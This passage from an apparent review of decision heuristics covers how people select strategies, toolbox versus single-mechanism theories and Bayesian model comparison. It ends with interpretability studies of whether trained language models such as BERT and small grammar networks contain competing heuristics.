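Callaway and colleagues compared these explanations by building models of how people choose. Their own model contains three types of heuristic. The first is jointmax. The second uses only the player's own payoffs and can be set anywhere between maximin and its optimistic opposite, which picks the action with the highest possible payoff. The third picks the best reply to the other player's predicted choice. A selector gives each heuristic a starting weight and raises it in games where the heuristic should do well.

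They estimated the mental costs from people's choices in the first 30 games and assumed these costs were the same in both environments. They then calculated which heuristics and starting weights would have earned the most in each environment after subtracting the costs. Any differences between the two sets of predictions therefore came from the environments. Finally, they predicted choices in the last 16 games, excluding the shared ones.

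The model correctly identified the most common action in 88 percent of cases. The main alternative, a quantal cognitive hierarchy model, assumes that some players choose at random, others reply to random play, and others reply to a mixture of the two. Its accuracy was 83 percent in the detailed results, though the paper's introduction gives 80 percent. Most of the difference came from the common-interest games, and the two models performed about equally well in the competing-interest games.

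When Callaway and colleagues added concern for the other player's payoff to the rival model, its accuracy rose to 85.5 percent, closing about half the gap. Such concern could therefore explain some of the behaviour. But a model that combined it with correct beliefs about what opponents would do was right in only 76 percent of cases.

The 88 percent figure is for new games of a familiar kind, not for the shared games, where the main evidence is that people's choices differed in the predicted direction. The model also had an advantage over the cognitive hierarchy model, because its selector used data on how the opposing players behaved in each game. That data can't be enough on its own for accurate predictions, though, because the model with correct beliefs also had it and did worst.

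People would not need to do these calculations themselves. Callaway and colleagues also simulated players who began with the same heuristics and, after each game, adjusted them slightly in the direction that would have earned more. This simple form of learning predicted how people played in the later games almost as well.

Earlier experience can also affect how much people plan. In *When models matter* (2026), participants made choices from different starting points. They could repeat whatever had earned a reward from the same starting point, or use their knowledge of how the task worked to apply what they had learned from one starting point to another. People whose starting point had changed more often during training relied more on this knowledge in a later test.

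### Cues that bring back a way of searching

Participants in the games experiment stayed in one environment until the shared games. People who move back and forth between environments could save time by remembering what worked in each, but they would need a cue to recognise which one they were in.

Goetmaeckers, Wu and colleagues, in *Environment-sensitive generalization and exploration strategies*, studied this with 274 people who played truffle farmers. Participants searched areas of forest, each a grid of 15 by 15 cells, and could dig 30 times in each area. There were two forests with different background colours. In both, nearby cells had similar rewards, and the similarity declined with the distance *d* between them:

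similarity = exp(−d² / 2λ²)

In the smooth forest, λ was 16, and in the rough forest it was 2. Two cells four steps apart therefore had a similarity of 0.97 in the smooth forest but only 0.14 in the rough one. In the smooth forest, a wide area around a good find was probably good too.

People generalised over longer distances in the smooth forest, but they might have worked out how smooth each area was from their first few digs, without remembering anything about the forest. To rule this out, Goetmaeckers and colleagues ended their third experiment (97 participants) with a surprise test. Participants saw grids with only two cells uncovered and had to estimate the reward in a third. Two cells are too few to show how smooth an area is, so the only useful cue was the forest in the background.

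With the smooth forest in the background, participants' estimates were closer to the reward in the nearest uncovered cell and to what their own earlier behaviour in the smooth forest would predict. Goetmaeckers and colleagues did not find the corresponding effect for the rough forest, so the evidence that people recalled a particular way of searching is clearer for the smooth one. The experiment took about half an hour, which suggests that people can learn such associations quickly.

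Not everyone adapted. Estimates of how far people generalised fell into two clusters, and Goetmaeckers and colleagues suggest that some participants treated the two forests as a single environment. Generalising more was associated with slightly lower earnings, even though the smooth forest allowed more generalisation. A forecaster who assumed everyone would learn the best way to search each forest would have been wrong about many participants.

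Goetmaeckers and colleagues describe both ways of searching with the same model, using a different value of λ for each. The cue could therefore have brought back a setting of one procedure rather than a separate heuristic.

### Routines that outlast their environment

People may carry on as before if nothing obvious marks a change in the environment. In *Adaptive flexibility and maladaptive routines in selecting fast and frugal decision strategies* (Bröder and Schiffer, 2006), participants played a stock-market game in which they repeatedly chose between companies on the basis of several yes-or-no attributes. At first, most found the strategy that suited the game's payoffs, whether this was take-the-best or weighted adding. After 80 decisions, the payoffs changed so that a different strategy was better, but most participants kept using the old one.

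A hint that something had changed helped only slightly, as did switching to a similar but different task. The routine was stronger among people who had become used to weighted adding, the strategy people tend to start with.

Participants were slow over their first 10 to 20 decisions, then sped up and did not slow down again when the payoffs changed. One explanation is that people think about how to decide only when a task is new, and then repeat what they have been doing. An earlier experiment by Bröder and Schiffer suggests that choosing a strategy takes attention. Take-the-best had a small advantage, and 60 percent of participants with no second task used it, compared with 26 percent of those who also had to count the nines in a stream of digits. The rest of the counting group mostly used strategies that combined more information, so the extra task seems to have made it harder to find the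 best strategy rather than harder to carry one out.

Rieskamp explains the slow adaptation with SSL, in which each success adds to a strategy's expectancy. Suppose weighted adding and take-the-best both start with an expectancy of 9 and each success adds 1. After 80 decisions in an environment that favours weighted adding, the expectancies might be 69 for weighted adding and 14 for take-the-best. When the environment changes, the person would choose take-the-best only 17 percent of the time. Even if weighted adding never succeeded again, take-the-best would need 55 more successes to catch up.

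Both explanations predict persistence, but they differ on what should end it. If people have stopped thinking about how to decide, a hint should prompt them to start again. In SSL, only payoffs change the expectancies, so a hint should have no effect. The small effect of the hint is closer to what SSL predicts, although participants may have noticed the hint without knowing how to respond.

### Old movements that return

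People can also return to an old habit they seemed to have given up. Researchers have studied this in detail in experiments on movement. Typically, a participant moves a handle towards a target while a motor pushes it sideways, and gradually learns to push back by the right amount. The motor then pushes in the opposite direction until the participant has unlearned this correction. In a final phase, the apparatus keeps the handle on a straight path, so there are no errors to learn from.

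*Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* reports experiments in which 19 participants unlearned their first correction. In the final phase, 17 of them began to make it again, an effect called spontaneous recovery. An observer who stopped watching after the unlearning phase would probably have concluded that the first habit was gone.

The usual explanation is that people learn through two processes, a slow one and a fast one whose effects also fade quickly. A short period with the opposite force affects mainly the fast process, and when that effect fades, the older correction reappears.

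Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, propose that people instead keep separate memories for different contexts and continually estimate which context they are in. The estimate follows Bayes' rule:

P(context | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | context) × P(context)

The evidence includes what people see and feel, and P(context) is how likely they thought the context was beforehand. The person's movement then combines the remembered corrections according to how probable each context seems:

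correction = Σ P(context | evidence) × correction for that context

Suppose someone has learned a correction of +10 for one force and −10 for the opposite one. If both contexts seem equally likely, the two corrections cancel out, and the person appears to have learned nothing. If the probability of the original context then rises to 80 percent, the correction becomes 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6, so the old habit returns without any new learning.

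The theory also predicts evoked recovery, in which people resume their old correction when the original force briefly returns, because the force is evidence that the old context is back. Heald and colleagues confirmed this experimentally. *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* shows that a simplified version of their model can also reproduce several earlier findings, including spontaneous recovery and the effects of sensory cues.

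These results don't rule out other mechanisms. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* reproduces both kinds of recovery with a model that includes slow and fast processes. If contextual inference causes the recovery, a forecaster needs to know which cues suggest the old context. If recovery comes from a slow process that hasn't yet faded, it is more useful to know how long the person practised each correction and how much time has passed.

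### What made prediction possible

Callaway and colleagues could predict how people would differ on the shared games because they had controlled what each person played beforehand. Without knowing this history, a forecaster could have done little better than predict the overall average. In game 1, 45 percent of all participants chose the efficient action, which is far from both the 64 percent in the common-interest groups and the 25 percent in the competing-interest groups. Predictions also became significantly worse when Callaway and colleagues applied the model for one environment to people from the other.

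They also had a short list of heuristics that people might be using, mostly taken from earlier research. They added jointmax after preliminary analyses suggested that participants often used it. To check whether the list left out anything important, they trained a neural network with far fewer built-in assumptions about how people choose. It was right in 87.3 percent of cases, and their own model, fitted to people's choices in the same way, was right in 87.5 percent. If many participants had been using a very different heuristic, the network should have been clearly more accurate than the model.

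Even so, these are predictions about groups. A quarter of the participants who were used to competing interests still chose the efficient action in game 1, and the model doesn't identify which ones. They may have learned less from the earlier games or arrived with a strong habit of cooperating.

Cues are easier to identify in the laboratory, too. The truffle test changed only the background, so Goetmaeckers and colleagues knew which cue had affected people's estimates. Everyday situations often contain cues to several past environments. Someone negotiating with a former colleague who now works for a competitor might look for a deal that suits them both, as they used to, or try to secure the best guaranteed result for their own side. Knowing whether they still think of the other person mainly as a colleague would help predict which they will do.

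## Several heuristics or one adjustable mechanism

Psychologists disagree about whether people have a repertoire of separate strategies, called a toolbox, or a single adjustable mechanism, called an adjustable spanner. Someone who relies on the best attribute in one situation and weighs all of them in another may have switched from take-the-best to weighted adding, or may have used the same decision process with different settings. Similarly, the truffle farmers may have searched both forests in the same way, with a different value of λ in each.

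Both sides accept that people adapt. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, brought together 11 experimental conditions in which people played a stock-market game that was new to them. The more take-the-best paid relative to weighted adding, the more people used it (correlation 0.83). The two sides disagree about what changes in people's thinking when they adapt.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

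One proposed mechanism is evidence accumulation. A person looks at the attributes one at a time, keeps a running total of how strongly they favour each option, and stops when one option is far enough ahead. The required lead, called the threshold, can vary between people and situations. Lee and Cummins (2004) and Newell (2005) developed this idea for choices like the city problem.

A natural measure of the evidence from one attribute is the logarithm of the odds that it is right:

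evidence = ln(validity / (1 − validity))

If the attributes' errors are independent, adding up these values gives the most accurate answer possible. Suppose four experts each recommend one of two stocks. The best expert recommends A, and the other three recommend B.

| Expert | Validity | Recommends | Evidence | Running total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | A | 2.20 | +2.20 |
| 2 | 0.8 | B | 1.39 | +0.81 |
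| 3 | 0.7 | B | 0.85 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.6 | B | 0.41 | −0.44 |

Two people who differ only in their threshold can make different choices. A person with a threshold of 1 stops after the first expert and chooses A, as take-the-best would. A person with a threshold of 3 never reaches that threshold, so they read all four recommendations and choose B, which is slightly ahead at the end. Weighing all the recommendations would also lead to B.

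Hausmann and Läge (2008) interpret the threshold as a person's "desired level of confidence". If both stocks seem equally good beforehand, a person with a threshold of 1 stops at 73 percent confidence, and a person with a threshold of 3 stops at 95 percent. They measured this level for each participant in a horse-race betting task, and it was a better explanation of how much information people looked up than a rule of stopping at the first good reason.

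A low threshold doesn't always reproduce take-the-best. If the first two experts rated the stocks equally, take-the-best would stop at the third expert, however unreliable that expert was. A person with a threshold of 1 would go on to the fourth expert, because 0.85 is below that threshold. If a person's threshold stays the same, a forecaster who has measured it can therefore predict when they will stop searching a new set of attributes. If the person has a repertoire of strategies instead, the forecaster also has to know whether the new attributes will make them change strategy.

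### A network that settles on an answer

Glöckner and Betsch (2008) proposed a different single mechanism, parallel constraint satisfaction, in which a person takes in all the visible information at once. They describe it as a small network with a node for each attribute and each option. It works as follows:

1. Each attribute has a positive link to an option it favours and a negative link to an option it counts against.
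2. A constant source feeds activation into the attribute nodes, and more reliable attributes receive more.
3. Activation flows from the attributes to the options and back again. An option that pulls ahead strengthens the attributes that support it and weakens the others, which puts it further ahead.
4. When the activations stop changing, the person chooses the more active option.

The number of rounds this takes predicts the decision time, and the final gap between the options predicts how confident the person will feel. Decision time therefore depends on how much the attributes conflict, not on how many there are. An extra attribute can speed up a decision if it agrees with the others, as Glöckner and Betsch later observed in experiments.

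The adjustable setting is a person's sensitivity to differences in reliability, P. It determines how much activation each attribute receives:

weight = (validity − 0.5)^P

In the stock example, P = 1 gives the first expert a weight of 0.4 and the other three a combined weight of 0.6, which favours B. P = 3 gives the first expert 0.064 and the others a combined 0.036, which favours A. A high P therefore has much the same effect as a low threshold, even though the person has looked at all the information.

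Both mechanisms still need a selector. If a deadline makes people rely on the best attribute, something has to lower the threshold or raise P when there is a deadline. Learning models of strategy selection address this problem for separate strategies, and a theory with one mechanism needs a similar account of how people learn which setting to use.

### When people stop looking

The repertoire and threshold accounts differ most clearly on when people should stop searching for information. Söllner and Bröder tested this in three experiments in *Toolbox or adjustable spanner?* (2016). Participants saw a board with some of the information already visible and could uncover the rest. The visible information favoured one option to varying degrees. If people follow a strategy's stopping rule, the strength of this evidence should not affect when they stop in the problems used in these experiments.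 If they have a threshold, they should stop at once when the visible evidence exceeds it and otherwise keep searching.

*Contrasting frameworks of multi-attribute decision making* (Söllner, 2015) reports that people were more likely to immediately stop searching for information when the visible evidence was stronger. A personal threshold also described most participants well, while the stopping rules of the usual strategies did not.

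Söllner and colleagues also showed people information that their apparent strategy would ignore. Someone using take-the-best should not be affected by an attribute further down the list. But participants changed their choices, searches and confidence in response to it. Bröder and Newell describe a similar result for people who choose the one option they recognise. Even under ideal conditions for this heuristic, other knowledge affected the decisions of half the participants.

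These findings count against strict versions of the heuristics. A defender of the repertoire could reply that free information is itself a cue that prompts people to switch to a strategy that uses more of it. This reply is useful only if the theory specifies in advance which information will have this effect.

The network model also has difficulties. In another of Söllner's projects, it described individual behaviour best when people could see all the information with almost no searching. When the display required some search, most people no longer behaved as it predicted. If people use a threshold when they search and a settling network when they don't, they have two mechanisms, and a theory has to explain how they come to use one or the other.

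*The right tool for the job?* (Newell and Lee, 2011) compared a threshold model with a simple repertoire model in two experiments. The repertoire model assumed that people chose randomly between take-the-best and a full calculation on each decision, whatever the problem was like. Each participant considered a fairly consistent amount of evidence, but the amount varied between participants. The threshold model described this pattern best, even under a criterion that penalises flexible models. This result is evidence against random choice between strategies, but it has less bearing on theories in which people learn which strategy suits which problem.

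### Telling them apart

When all the information is visible, researchers can't observe when people stop looking, and the choices themselves may reveal little. *Empirical comparison of the adjustable spanner and the adaptive toolbox models* (Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments of this kind. A repertoire of strategies predicted people's choices better than a single adjustable strategy, both for the choices used to fit the models and for new ones. The researchers concluded that people switch between using as little information as possible and using all of it. But in their simulations, the two models predicted the same choices on nearly all problems, and only a small subset could distinguish them.

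A person can also appear to weigh several attributes together while using only one at a time. *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* (Atun, de Gardelle and Usher, 2026) simulates someone who compares job candidates on a single attribute, picked at random each time with probability proportional to its importance. With importance weights of 3, 2 and 1, this person uses the most important attribute half the time, the next a third of the time and the last a sixth of the time. Over many choices, each attribute has the same relative influence as it would if the person weighed all three every time.

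This rule is right only 73 percent of the time with three attributes. A version that skips an attribute if the candidates differ on it by less than 3 points reaches 83 percent. The 54 participants in Atun and colleagues' experiment averaged 84 percent over problems with three, four or five attributes, so accuracy alone could not exclude the rule for many of them.

Response times were more informative. When one candidate is much better on one attribute and much worse on another, a person who looks at a single attribute sees a large difference either way and should decide quickly. Someone who weighs everything should be no faster, because the differences partly cancel out. In the simulations with three attributes, the single-attribute rule produced a correlation of −0.18 between decision time and the spread of these differences. Among participants whose accuracy didn't show which strategy they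 used, the average correlations were 0.05, 0.01 and −0.02 for three, four and five attributes. Between 63 and 69 percent of all participants made choices closer to weighing everything than to take-the-best, and take-the-best was the best fit for the rest.

*Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* (Forst and Glöckner, 2026) used decision times and confidence ratings as well as choices. In the study, 128 people chose between stocks in 60 problems, each with four experts whose reliability was shown on the screen. Of these participants, 67 were told to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the other 61 to reflect and take their time. If careful thought means applying a rule step by step, the second group should have included more people whose responses fitted such a rule.

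The instructions changed behaviour. The average decision took 5.6 seconds in the intuitive group and 9.2 seconds in the deliberate group, and agreement with the statistically best answer rose from 87 to 91 percent. But Forst and Glöckner found no significant difference between the groups in which models fitted best. Overall, the network model fitted 59 percent of participants best, weighted adding 28 percent, and take-the-best or tallying 13 percent. When they tested the models on choices not used for fitting, the network model's share rose to 74 percent of the intuitive group and 66 percent of the deliberate group.

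Every model agreed with more than 80 percent of people's choices on average, so comparing them depended heavily on the other measures. Decision times favoured the network model. Weighted adding and tallying involve the same number of steps on every problem in this experiment, so they can't explain why some problems took longer. The network model's predictions correlated with individual decision times, but only at 0.25. Weighted adding predicted confidence about as well as the network model did (0.35 against 0.33).

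Forst and Glöckner compared the network only with single strategies that a person would use on all 60 problems. They didn't test a model that switches between strategies, so their result doesn't show that one network is better than a repertoire. Each person also received only one kind of instruction. The experiment is good evidence that thinking for longer need not mean thinking in a different way, but it doesn't show whether the same people would switch if a different strategy began to work better.

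Results from other experiments with open displays vary widely. Pachur (2022) reviewed them and found that some report widespread use of strategies that ignore attributes, even though people could see all the information at once.

### The danger of adding more heuristics

A repertoire of heuristics can explain almost any behaviour if researchers can add a new heuristic whenever none of the existing ones matches someone's choices. At the extreme, a separate heuristic for every person and situation would fit the data perfectly but give no prediction for a new person or situation. *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models* (Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, 2013) calls this problem strategy sprawl.

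They first turn the repertoire into a model that assigns a probability to each choice:

p(choice | repertoire) = Σ_j β_j · p(choice | strategy j)

β_j is the probability of using strategy *j*, and the β values add up to 1. Then they compare models by their Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = p(data | model 1) / p(data | model 2)

Each of these probabilities is an average over all the settings a model allows, weighted by how plausible each setting was before the data came in. A flexible model allows many settings, and most of them predict the data badly, which lowers the average. An extra strategy therefore has to improve the predictions enough to make up for the flexibility it adds.

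A simplified calculation shows the size of this penalty. Suppose strategies 1 and 2 disagree on 40 of 80 problems, and a person who never makes mistakes always follows strategy 1. A model with only that strategy gives the choices a probability of 1. A repertoire of both gives them a probability of β^40, where β is the chance of using strategy 1. If every value of β from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, the average is

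∫₀¹ β^40 dβ = 1/41

The choices are therefore 41 times as probable under the single strategy, even though the repertoire could fit them perfectly with β set to 1. Scheibehenne and colleagues obtained a Bayes factor of 40 in a similar simulation that also allowed for mistakes.

They then simulated a person who used one strategy for 64 choices and another for 16. The two strategies would have given the same answer on about half of those 16 problems, so roughly eight deviating choices were enough to produce a Bayes factor of 19 in favour of the repertoire. The method is much less sensitive when people are erratic. When the simulated person guessed half the time, the Bayes factor in favour of a single strategy fell from 40 to 4. For a person who used both strategies equally often and also guessed half the time, the Bayes factor in favour of the repertoire was only 8, but it rose to 84 with twice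 as many choices.

Scheibehenne and colleagues applied the method to the last 48 choices of each participant in Rieskamp and Otto's experiment. In the environment that rewarded take-the-best, a repertoire of take-the-best and weighted adding described 16 of 20 people better than take-the-best alone did. In the environment that rewarded weighted adding, weighted adding alone described 14 of 20 people better than the repertoire did. This difference fits people's tendency to start with weighted adding, since those who had to learn take-the-best may not have given up weighted adding completely.

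A Bayes factor only compares models that researchers have thought of, so the better of two models can still describe the data poorly. The result also depends on which parameter values the researchers consider plausible before seeing the data.

### Estimating each person's repertoire

The repertoires that Scheibehenne and colleagues tested use each strategy with the same probability on every problem. In *What's in the Adaptive Toolbox and How Do People Choose From It?*, Mohnert, Pachur and Lieder (2019) tried to work out which strategies each person has and how they choose among them. They used an earlier data set in which 64 people chose one gamble from each of 276 pairs, in two sessions a week apart. They considered 11 strategies, including weighted adding and minimax, which is maximin applied to gambles.

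For each person, they started with the single strategy that best predicted the person's choices, then added others one at a time. They kept the combination that best predicted a separate group of choices and tested it on further choices.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Weighted adding for everyone | 65.8% |
| Best single strategy for each person | 69.4% |
| Personal repertoire, strategy picked at random | 65.7% |
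| Personal repertoire, strategy picked by costs and benefits | 73.3% |
| Prospect theory | 76.9% |

A model that picked at random from a person's repertoire of strategies was less accurate than one that used only the person's best strategy. It was more accurate only when it chose based on the problem, weighing each strategy's expected payoff against the number of steps it takes. The estimated repertoires contained 4.3 strategies on average. About 80 percent included weighted adding, and 71 percent included minimax.

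Prospect theory, which predicted best on this test, is a single adjustable mechanism. It uses one formula for every gamble, which transforms the payoffs and probabilities (for example, by giving unlikely outcomes extra weight) and has a few settings that differ from person to person. But it was less accurate than the repertoire model about how well people would do. The gambles that participants chose were worth 131 points on average, while the repertoire model predicted 143 and prospect theory predicted 113.

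A more recent comparison also favoured a single rule. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models propose psychological theories as computer programs, design experiments to distinguish between them, collect people's choices online and revise the weaker theory. The system started with take-the-best and weighted adding. After ten experiments with 250 people, it had arrived at one theory of each kind.

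In the single-mechanism theory, people raise each attribute's validity to a power, γ, before adding up the evidence, and γ differs from person to person. A γ of 0 makes all attributes count equally, as in tallying, a γ of 1 gives weighted adding, and a large γ gives take-the-best. For the four experts above, a γ of 10 gives the best expert a weight of 0.35 and the other three a total of 0.14. The repertoire theory assumes that each person chooses at random between take-the-best and a similar adjustable version of weighted adding, with their own probability of choosing each.

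Jagadish and colleagues measured the squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people who chose each option. This error averaged 0.0097 for the single rule and 0.0482 for the repertoire. The single rule also did better than take-the-best, tallying and ordinary weighted adding on an older data set that the system had not used. But the repertoire again had no way of matching strategies to problems, and such matching determined the result in Mohnert and colleagues' comparison. Because the scores are based on group averages, they can't be used to tell whether any individual switched strategies.

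### One learner, several heuristics

A repertoire could also be a useful description of behaviour even if no one built the heuristics in. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, trained a neural network on many choice problems so that it learned how to approach new ones, while a penalty kept its computations simple. They did not give it take-the-best, tallying or any other heuristic. What it learned depended on what it could know about the attributes:

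| What the network knows | How it comes to decide |
|---|---|
| The order of importance of the attributes | By the most important attribute alone |
| That higher values are always better | By counting all attributes equally |
| Neither | By a separate weight for each attribute |

These predictions make intuitive sense. If you know which attribute matters most but not by how much, relying on it is reasonable and takes little effort. If you know only that every attribute counts in an option's favour, you have no reason to treat one as more important than another. Binz and colleagues tested the predictions in three experiments with people, a large majority of whom used a heuristic when the theory predicted they would.

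These simulations show that the same network design can produce behaviour that psychologists would describe as different heuristics. An observer who saw take-the-best in one setting and tallying in another therefore could not conclude that each heuristic had its own mechanism. The simulations don't show a single trained network changing approach from one problem to the next, because the network learned each approach from experience with one kind of environment.

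Bhatia (2015), in *Choice Rules and Accumulator Networks*, makes the same point with a network that accumulates preferences over time. The network can reproduce choices like those of take-the-best, as well as tallying and a rule that weights all attributes equally. Bhatia concludes that the rule-based and network approaches are compatible. Wichary and Smolen (2016), in *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection*, propose one neural mechanism for both weighted adding and take-the-best, and use it to explain how stress and emotion affect the way people decide.

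### Three different claims

The statement that a person or an AI model "has several heuristics" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

Saying that a person or model uses several heuristics can mean that several rules describe the behaviour. To support this, researchers have to show that a repertoire of rules predicts new choices better than any single rule, including one with adjustable settings. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues found this for people's choices with open displays, but prospect theory did better than the repertoire on Mohnert and colleagues' gambles.

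It can also mean that separable parts implement the rules. Disabling the part that produces take-the-best should then leave tallying intact. Choices, response times and confidence ratings can make such a structure more or less plausible, but none of the experiments in this dispute tested it directly. Researchers can test it more easily in neural networks, by disabling parts of the network (ablation).

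Finally, it can mean that context determines which rule governs the response. The best test is to keep the problem the same and change only a cue, as Goetmaeckers and colleagues did with the background of the truffle forest. A single mechanism could pass this test if the cue moved its threshold, and a person with two separate heuristics would fail it if they chose between them at random.

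## Whether one trained network holds several heuristics

Ablation can help show whether one neural network contains several heuristics, but some evidence that seems to bear on this question comes from comparing different networks. Suppose a developer trains 100 networks on the four pairs of cities for which take-the-best and tallying give the same answer. On the fifth pair, 60 networks choose the first city and 40 choose the second. This split doesn't show that any one network contains several heuristics, because each may have learned just one.

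If a network contains only one of the two rules, a developer can test it on one pair for which the rules give different answers, and then predict its answers to other such pairs. This doesn't work if the network contains both rules, because it may use one on the test pair and the other on the next.

### Same training, different rules

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right with either a word-order rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb ("does") to the front, or a sentence-structure rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary. The two rules agree on every question in the training data but disagree on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the word-order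 rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

For each version of the training data, Qin and colleagues trained 50 models that differed only in their random seed, a number that sets the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. All the models answered every familiar question correctly. Their behaviour when the rules disagreed depended on other sentences in the training data, which they only had to copy. When none of the copied sentences had a clause between the subject and its verb, as the sentence about the singing unicorn does, all 50 models failed to learn the sentence-structure rule. When every copied sentence had such a clause, the models strongly favoured that rule. This is probably because a language model also learns to predict the words of the sentences it copies. If a clause separates a verb from its subject, the neighbouring words are a poor guide to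 the verb, so keeping track of the structure helps the model predict it.

The random seed mattered most when the training data contained both kinds of sentence. Some models then learned the sentence-structure rule and were right 100 percent of the time when the two rules gave different answers, while others learned the word-order rule and were never right in those cases. An average would hide this difference, because a score of 50 percent across all the models could mean that half are always right and half always wrong.

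Other models never settled. Qin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 training steps and measured its instability as the average change in accuracy between tests:

instability = (1/T) Σ_t |accuracy_t − accuracy_{t−1}|

where T is the number of tests. If a model's accuracy went from 20 to 80 to 30 to 90 percent, the average change would be about 57 points, even though its accuracy on familiar questions stayed at 100 percent throughout. The variety of sentence structures in the copied sentences also made a difference. With fewer than 5 structures, models applied the sentence-structure rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was often unstable, and with 50 or more, models reliably settled on the rule.

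The models that settled are good evidence that networks differ, because each behaved as if it had one rule. The unstable models are harder to interpret. Qin and colleagues attribute the swings to competition between the rules, but accuracy alone can't show whether a model contains both rules at once or keeps replacing one with the other.

### Two grammatical rules in one network

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) looked for both rules inside individual networks trained on the same task. They kept each network's weights fixed and used a search procedure to choose which of its 48 attention heads to leave on and which to switch off. They ran the search with three goals. The results below are for a network that had trained for 15,000 steps and did not yet follow the sentence-structure rule consistently.

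| Goal of the search | Correct when the rules disagree |
|---|---|
| None (all heads left on) | 30% |
| Do well on the training data | 23% |
| Follow the sentence-structure rule | 100% |
| Do well on the training data but fail when the rules disagree | 0% |

The last of these subnetworks still answered every familiar question correctly, so it behaved exactly like the word-order rule. The same network therefore contained two sets of heads that perfectly followed different rules, one based on sentence structure and the other on word order, although its overall behaviour matched neither rule.

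Ahuja and colleagues repeated the search throughout training. They found a word-order subnetwork from about step 6,000 and a sentence-structure subnetwork from about step 9,000, when the whole network was right only 5 percent of the time. Both remained for most of the 300,000 steps, even as the whole network moved towards the sentence-structure rule. The word-order rule may therefore survive as a suppressed heuristic, one that a network still contains but that doesn't show in its behaviour on familiar inputs.

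The same searches failed on networks with random weights, which suggests that they found these rules in the trained networks instead of creating them. The search could plausibly have created a rule, because 48 switches can be set in about 280 trillion ways and the search for the sentence-structure rule had only 100 examples of the desired behaviour to guide it. Ahuja and colleagues also trained networks on data with 10,000 extra examples that fitted only the sentence-structure rule. They could no longer find a word-order subnetwork, even after trying 128 combinations of search settings. When the extra examples fitted only the word-order rule, they found no sentence-structure subnetwork. This is strong evidence that both rules develop because the original training data fits both.

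Whether a network contains both subnetworks may also depend on its number of heads. Networks with 4 or 16 heads per layer also contained both, but the searches found neither, on average, in networks with one head per layer. The single-head networks followed the sentence-structure rule slightly more often than those with 4 heads per layer, so they may have worked in some other way.

The searches show that each rule can run on its own, but not how the complete network uses the two rules. The two subnetworks could share heads, and the complete network could combine their outputs on every sentence or rely on just one of them. Researchers could test this by disabling only the heads that belong to one subnetwork and checking whether the network's answers change to those of the other rule.

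### A better rule that needs the shortcut

*The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) tested whether separate subnetworks could also explain the behaviour of BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut is to answer yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. This often works, but it wrongly gives a yes for the pair "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor".

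Bhaskar and colleagues first removed about half of the model's parts in 12 different ways, each time trying to preserve its answers. All 12 subnetworks stayed within 3 percentage points of the full model on ordinary sentence pairs, but they differed widely on pairs where the shortcut fails. For example, "The actor ran" does not follow from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 4.1 to 50.2 percent. Some subnetworks did better on conditional sentences and others on swapped subjects and objects. When 70 percent of the parts were removed, the subnetworks were still right on about 75 percent of ordinary pairs but got almost all the difficult ones wrong.

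Bhaskar and colleagues found evidence that BERT does not keep the shortcut and a better rule in separate places. If it did, the subnetworks that used only the shortcut should have shared few attention heads with the others, but nine heads appeared in every subnetwork, when chance would have produced almost no overlap. The model should also have needed fewer parts once it had switched to the better rule, but the number needed to match its performance on difficult sentence pairs rose as it got better at them. The nine heads, which Bhaskar and colleagues call the heuristic core, were already in place before the model started to improve on these pairs, and four of them mainly linked words that occurred in both sentences.

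They then disabled core heads in the full model:

| Heads disabled | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on pairs with subject and object swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| All three | 80.4% | 3.6% |

BERT accepted nearly every swapped pair when all three heads were disabled, as the shortcut would predict. Disabling heads that help compute the shortcut therefore made the model rely on it more. Other heads probably use the core's output to detect when matching words are misleading, and can't override the shortcut without it. Deleting the core would therefore make BERT less reliable, and a test on ordinary pairs would show little of the damage.

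Bhaskar and colleagues found a similar core of eight heads when they trained BERT to recognise questions with the same meaning. Five of the eight were also in the first core, so BERT may have been able to detect repeated words before fine-tuning. But the full model got only 14.8 percent of the difficult question pairs right, so there was little good generalisation to explain. The main results also held for two other models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion or more weights may generalise differently.

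These results are compatible with those of Ahuja and colleagues. In the question task, the two rules are alternatives, because once a network has found the main verb, the word-order rule's choice of auxiliary doesn't help it. Word matches, by contrast, are useful in almost any method of comparing two sentences. BERT had also learned from a lot of ordinary text before fine-tuning, while the grammar networks started from random weights. A network may therefore contain two alternative rules for one task and, for another, a simple rule that a better one builds on.

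### Arithmetic from narrow patterns

Some networks seem to combine far more than two heuristics. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, solved problems such as 226 − 68. They looked mainly at neurons, small units that work alongside the attention heads. A neuron becomes more or less active depending on its input, and its activity raises or lowers the scores of possible answers. Roughly,

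score of an answer = Σ_n (activity of neuron *n* × its effect on that answer)

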